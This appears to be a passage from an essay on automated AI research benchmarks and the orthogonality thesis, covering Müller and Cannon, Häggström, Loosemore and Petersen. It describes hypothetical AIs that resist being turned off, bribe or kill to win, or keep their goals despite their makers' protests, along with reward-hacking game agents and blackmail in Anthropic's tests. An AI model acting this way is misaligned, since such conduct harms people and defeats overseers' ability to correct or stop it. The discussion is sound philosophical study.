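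In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of AI progress, is more cautious about whether the process would keep accelerating. He describes it as a loop in which a higher score on the index gives more research labour, more labour gives more total research effort, and more effort gives a higher score. METR's findings suggest that the first link is much stronger than he had thought. They are weaker evidence about the second link, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

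There may also be a limit to how much research teams can gain by working in parallel. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, observes that a second research team making the same discovery as the first adds almost nothing, whereas a second factory making the same product adds to output. However, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that more efficient algorithms can make experiments faster.

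All of this concerns how fast the feedback loop runs. Davidson's loop starts and ends with a benchmark score, so it could keep accelerating without showing how good the system is at diplomacy. METR itself considers the link between its figures and wider real-world ability uncertain.

### Research judgement

Some parts of AI research are themselves hard to score, so they offer an early test of the hidden premise. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. On eight open-ended research tasks, the model designed each experiment and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent did the programming so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Each run ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert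 attempt at each task as the standard.

Of the 20 models tested, the best, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. If an expert needed 30 hours of computing to reach a certain result, Opus would need about 13. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus is probably more efficient than these experts, but it is hard to say by how much.

The efficiency with which the leading models reach a given result has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results has kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Over a year, these rates would multiply efficiency by about 16 and the quality of final results by less than two.

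TasteVal gives the model a problem and scores the outcome, so it does not test whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) come closer to testing this in *TASTE*. They asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and another human researcher would agree about 77 percent of the time. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed.

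METR found a similar contrast later in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on skills relevant to speeding up AI research, and found that these skills are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had earlier found that the length of task leading models can complete was doubling every four months. The new tests add much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at programming. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff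 judged none of the designs useful.

The failure to design tests matters here because automated researchers trying to improve a system's diplomacy would first need a good way to measure it. Without one, they would optimise for the wrong thing. But METR's result describes current public models, and the argument is about systems that are better than people at all of AI research. If designing tests is part of AI research, such systems would be good at it by definition. That makes the argument easier to defend but its first step much harder to achieve, because the "narrow" system would already need sound judgement about other domains.

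### A test of the missing step

None of these studies isolates the effect of better AI research on performance in other domains. The training experiments on mathematics and logic puzzles don't either, because they measure how much a model's training transfers rather than whether its designer has found a better learning method.

An experiment could start with one model and let automated researchers improve it for six months, with no new data from outside AI research. The original and improved models would then both learn several jobs that played no part in the research, such as running a small shop or settling disputes between tenants. People would judge the results without knowing which model produced them. Suppose the original needs 200 attempts to do a new programming job well, and the improved model needs 20. If the number falls as far for running the shop, the hidden premise holds for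 that job, but if it stays at 200, Reed is right about shops.

A third model, improved for the same six months with data from real businesses, would show how much deployment adds. Comparing ordinary releases can't separate these effects, because if the next Claude does better on Epoch's office tasks, the cause could be a better learning method or more practice at office work.

It may take months to find out whether a shop makes a profit. A lab that compared training methods by shop profits could complete only a few rounds a year, however fast its automated researchers worked. To go faster, it would need a quick test that reliably predicted the results of the slow test, and it would have to run the slow test many times to check that the predictions were reliable.

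## Whether a superintelligence could fail to understand or question its goals

Gaps in understanding usually make a system worse at its task, as when KataGo had trouble with rings of stones. A system might also have no sense of which tasks are worth doing, but it is less obvious that this would make it worse at its task. The standard example is a machine that outthinks everyone on Earth and uses its abilities only to make as many paperclips as possible. It would be extremely good at making paperclips, but most people would say that it had missed something important.

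### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Under this "orthogonality thesis", a superintelligence could have "more or less any final goal". It might want only to count the grains of sand on an island. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe a contrary, unspoken assumption that AI will become more moral as it becomes more capable.

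The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns which agents are possible, so it doesn't imply that developers are likely to build a paperclip maximiser or could easily give an AI whatever goal they chose.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which is close to the definitions based on reaching goals. He distinguishes this from rationality in a richer sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought the preference irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner,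 and so intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

If the thesis is true, a system could surpass people in almost every domain and never regard making paperclips as a silly goal. In that case, either recognizing that the goal is silly is not a kind of understanding, or a superintelligence can lack a kind of understanding that most adults have.

### Müller and Cannon's argument

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that people who use the thesis to warn of human extinction rely on two different meanings of "intelligence". They reconstruct the usual argument like this:

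1. There is a realistic chance that people will build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise needs general intelligence, meaning the broad kind that humans have, but to a greater degree. A chess program threatens nobody because it considers nothing except chess. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things outside the game and realise, for instance, that it would win more often if it had more computing power or if its opponents were dead.

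Müller and Cannon call this moving between frames, where a frame is whatever an agent currently treats as relevant. An adult who plays chess with a small child may decide that the point is to have fun, and let the child win. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, but a general must keep asking which goals matter now, and may give up a battle to win the war.

The second premise needs only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal that somebody else has supplied. An agent with this skill alone never asks whether its goal is good, so it could have any goal. A generally intelligent agent could question its goal, as a person brought up to count grains of sand could think about it and stop. Müller and Cannon therefore doubt the second premise if it is about general intelligence and the first if it is about instrumental intelligence, but the argument is valid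 only if both premises are about the same kind.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++. Believers in the usual argument expect it to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. They don't expect it to work out that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to expect the first set of conclusions but not the second.

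One could defend the argument by saying that no goal is better than any other, so a system that reflected on its goals would have nothing to discover. But then extinction would be bad only by the speaker's standards, and Müller and Cannon note that people who warn of extinction do not state or defend this assumption. One could also say that the program might see that its goal is wrong and still have no motivation to change. Müller and Cannon accept that this is possible but think it needs its own defence. They do not conclude that AI is safe, since a system with only instrumental intelligence could still do great damage.

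### Reflecting on a goal without changing it

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, because people can, but argues that it would seldom change them. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. Switching would mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its original goal.

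The maximiser will change its goal if the change produces more paperclips. In Häggström's example, a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser rewrites its goal at once, which takes it well outside its usual frame, but it does so only to get more paperclips.

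Häggström also replies to the complaint about the Go program that a superintelligence could certainly *consider* whether killing everyone is bad, but might not *conclude* that it is. Greater intelligence makes some conclusions harder to reach because they are false, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone is not bad when the number of wins stays the same.

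Häggström recognises that most people don't mean this by "bad". But even if the word refers to suffering, the program could agree that its plan causes suffering and carry on, much as someone can agree that eating bacon breaks a religion's rules and still eat it.

Readers made a similar objection in an online discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper. They pointed out that the orthogonality thesis concerns how intelligence relates to goals and leaves beliefs about ethics open. The Go program could believe that promises matter and that some things are more important than Go, and still keep playing.

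In one reader's thought experiment, you learn that everyone you love is in a secret prison, and that you are in a lifelike simulation whose other inhabitants feel nothing. If white loses a certain game of Go in the simulation, everyone in the prison will be tortured forever. You would not hesitate to bribe or threaten the character playing black, although you would understand honour and promises as well as ever. This shows that one can understand a moral consideration and give it no weight in a particular case. It is weaker evidence that a mind could give no weight to any moral consideration, because in the story you care about the game for a moral reason.

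Another reader thought AIXI was a counterexample, since it is as general as an agent can be and never gives up the reward it is designed to pursue. But AIXI can't reason about whether to want that reward, so it doesn't show that an agent could question its goal and still keep it. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues for a narrower version of the thesis that covers physically possible agents as well as idealised ones like AIXI.

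Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people do revise their goals. Some of these revisions are only changes of means. A person who gives up chocolate after reading about its fat content may have wanted to be thin all along. But this explanation is too easy, because one can suppose a deeper goal behind any change. Petersen (2016) uses the example of Scrooge, who comes to value cheer over money. One could say that Scrooge always wanted happiness and found a better way to achieve it, but "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists of is much the same as choosing a new goal.

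Even if a superintelligence did revise its goals, the results might not be good. Two nationalists from rival countries could reflect for years without either changing sides. An AI that began with harmless goals might also adopt harmful ones after reflection.

Müller and Cannon are right that a system needs to change frames to be capable across many domains. Deep Blue could not foresee someone kicking the table because it had only one frame. But their opponents have the stronger argument about motives, since an agent can examine its goal from every perspective and find no reason, by its own standards, to want something else.

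### Knowledge of what people value

An agent might lack knowledge of what people value, the ability to reason about ethics, or the motive to act on either. A kind tourist may offend people because he doesn't know what they value. A con artist may know what his victims value and be able to discuss fairness at length, but have no motive to act on that knowledge or reasoning.

Much of the older debate was about whether a superintelligence would know what its makers wanted. In 2012 Gary Marcus suggested that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) calls such stories incoherent, arguing that a machine too clever for anyone to stop could not be so confused about its makers' intentions. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had earlier made much the same argument about Yudkowsky's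 example of an AI that learns to value smiling faces and fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces.

Loosemore adds that the machine would know its own reasoning was fallible. Its concepts would have vague boundaries, its probabilities would contain errors, and it would have to cut its searches short. When the programmers objected to the drip, it should therefore suspect that it had made a mistake. It could press on only by treating its conclusions as beyond question, which contradicts what it knows about itself.

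Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, answered an earlier form of this objection in 2013. Bensinger argued that a superintelligence could know precisely what its makers meant and not care. Its makers might try to avoid this by telling it to do what they mean, but they would have to build that instruction into an early version, before it was clever enough to understand them. If they got the instruction slightly wrong, the later version would see the error and have no reason to correct it.

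A forum reply to Loosemore, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, points out that the machine need not think itself infallible. It could be 99 percent sure that the drip will raise pleasure as its code defines it, and 60 percent sure that its makers will approve. If they protest, the second figure drops to zero and the first stays the same. The machine has changed its belief about its makers, but it will change its plan only if its goal depends on their approval. Loosemore's objection is therefore sound for a machine whose goal is to do what people want, but not for one whose goal is a quantity in its code.

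Language models have made crude misreadings of goals less likely. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who stress that these models consistently show high moral understanding and so are much less prone to exploit badly worded goals. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* discusses whether researchers at MIRI should now think it easier to give AI good values, since GPT-4 seems to follow directions and respect moral limits fairly well. It also warns against concluding that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand human values.

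Ignorance of what people value would seriously limit a system's abilities. In the epidemic described earlier, a system that didn't know why families wash their dead could not predict that they would continue despite a ban, or find a substitute they would accept. It would also be poor at negotiating, selling and running a company. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense must therefore know what people value, however it uses that knowledge.

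### The ability to reason about ethics

Ethics is presumably a domain of interest, so Bostrom's definition of superintelligence seems to require superhuman ability in ethics. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, accepts that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers and give the best answers about what one ought to do. Superhuman ability is harder to define in ethics because philosophers have no agreed set of right answers to judge a machine against.

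A superintelligence would probably need much of the ability to reason about ethics for other work. People who reason about ethics look for contradictions, notice when two cases are relevantly alike, and imagine a situation from someone else's position, as lawyers and diplomats also do. A system that could not see why a rule was unfair to tenants would give landlords bad advice about how a court might decide. A system could perhaps lack these skills only on moral questions, but anyone who claims this would have to explain how it kept them everywhere else.

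Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, draws on child development to suggest that sensitivity to ethics may grow out of the same learning that lets a child predict the world. On this view, removing that sensitivity from a general intelligence would damage its other abilities. Infants can tell what other people are trying to do by about nine months, and they gradually learn that others may want and believe different things. By three or four, children question rules from people in authority if they think the rules are harmful or unfair.

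### The motive to act

Psychopathy is the nearest human parallel to a mind that understands morality but has no motive to follow it. *Rational, emotional, or both?* discusses the possibility that psychopathic people can tell right from wrong but are not motivated enough to act accordingly. Another study states a similar finding in its title, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*. However, psychopathy may also affect some moral judgments. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that it affects people's judgments about frightening others.

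Railton also cites evidence that psychopaths have serious trouble with attention, self-control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. If a lack of moral motives caused these problems, a superintelligence would need such motives to avoid them. But the lack of moral motives and the other problems might both come from a third feature of the brain that a machine would not share. People with "Machiavellian" personalities can be quite intelligent and do well for a long time by taking advantage of others.

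Railton replies that it is easier to exploit a community than to build one. Self-driving cars that pool what they learn will handle more situations than cars that hoard their data to gain an advantage. This is a good argument that a superintelligence would need to cooperate, but it could do so for selfish reasons, keeping its promises as long as a good reputation was useful. Thousands of copies with the same goal could also share everything they learned without concern for ethics.

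Current training methods provide some evidence that a system's ability does not determine its motives. Dung observes that developers can use reinforcement learning to train a system to excel at collecting almost any reward they specify. Some game-playing programs learn to move in circles forever because that earns points, although it makes no sense as a way to play. Ethical training also made Claude much less likely to blackmail people in Anthropic's tests, though the model presumably already knew that blackmail is wrong.

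A system that lacks a moral motive is therefore not necessarily less capable, at least when it can gain from acting as if it had one. If understanding is whatever supports correct prediction and action in new cases, the paperclip maximiser meets the requirement for prediction. Whether it also meets the requirement for action depends on whether its actions are judged by its own goal or by an outside standard.

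### Why moral realists disagree

Moral realists believe some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. If they are correct, a superintelligence might discover that suffering matters and paperclips don't, much as it might discover a theorem, and then change its goal.

Häggström points out that moral realism alone would not be enough, because a sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to learn the moral truth, and learning it would have to compel the agent to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it, but concedes that most of his argument would fail if it were true. His claim that a real paperclip maximiser would never switch goals assumes that goals can be that stable, which is part of what realists dispute.

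Internalism is the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, around 27 percent would hold both. Dung expects the overlap to be smaller, because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

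Dung also argues that internalism, the view that genuine moral judgements motivate whoever makes them, does not rule out a paperclip maximiser. Internalists accept that a professor of ethics could write brilliantly about duty and have no motivation to act on it. They say that this professor only uses moral words and does not make genuine moral judgements. They could say the same of a machine that says killing is wrong while it turns everyone into paperclips, but the machine would still kill people.

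Bostrom similarly replies that even if fully understanding moral facts would motivate anyone, an agent might lack the faculty for fully understanding them and still plan superbly. This concedes to the realist that such a machine would have a gap in its understanding, but the gap would not reduce its ability to achieve its goals.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives an argument that does not depend on internalism. Even "make paperclips" is too vague to program in full, because it leaves open whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper. A superintelligence would have to learn what its goal means by making its beliefs and aims fit together. It would also have to cooperate with its future selves and copies, and so would see no sharp line between its own goals and those of the agents that came before and after it. Petersen counts its human designers, and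 other people too, among these agents. Fitting everyone's goals together is close to what many philosophers mean by ethical reasoning.

The argument is weakest where it moves from copies to designers. A machine has a reason to help its copies because they share its goal, but its designers may not share that goal. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 percent. He also admits that the argument doesn't cover a goal simple enough to specify exactly, such as making objects of a given alloy, shape and size.

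*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values on different grounds. It argues that evolved creatures learn what they need to know to survive and flourish, so their values shape their intelligence from the start. This is plausible for animals, but nobody has to build an AI that way. Dung leaves open whether developers could train a system to do a wide range of complex real-world tasks using any reward they liked. A system rewarded only for making paperclips might never get enough practice at medicine or law to become good at them. Its developers would then have to reward it for many other things during training, though none of them would have to be moral.
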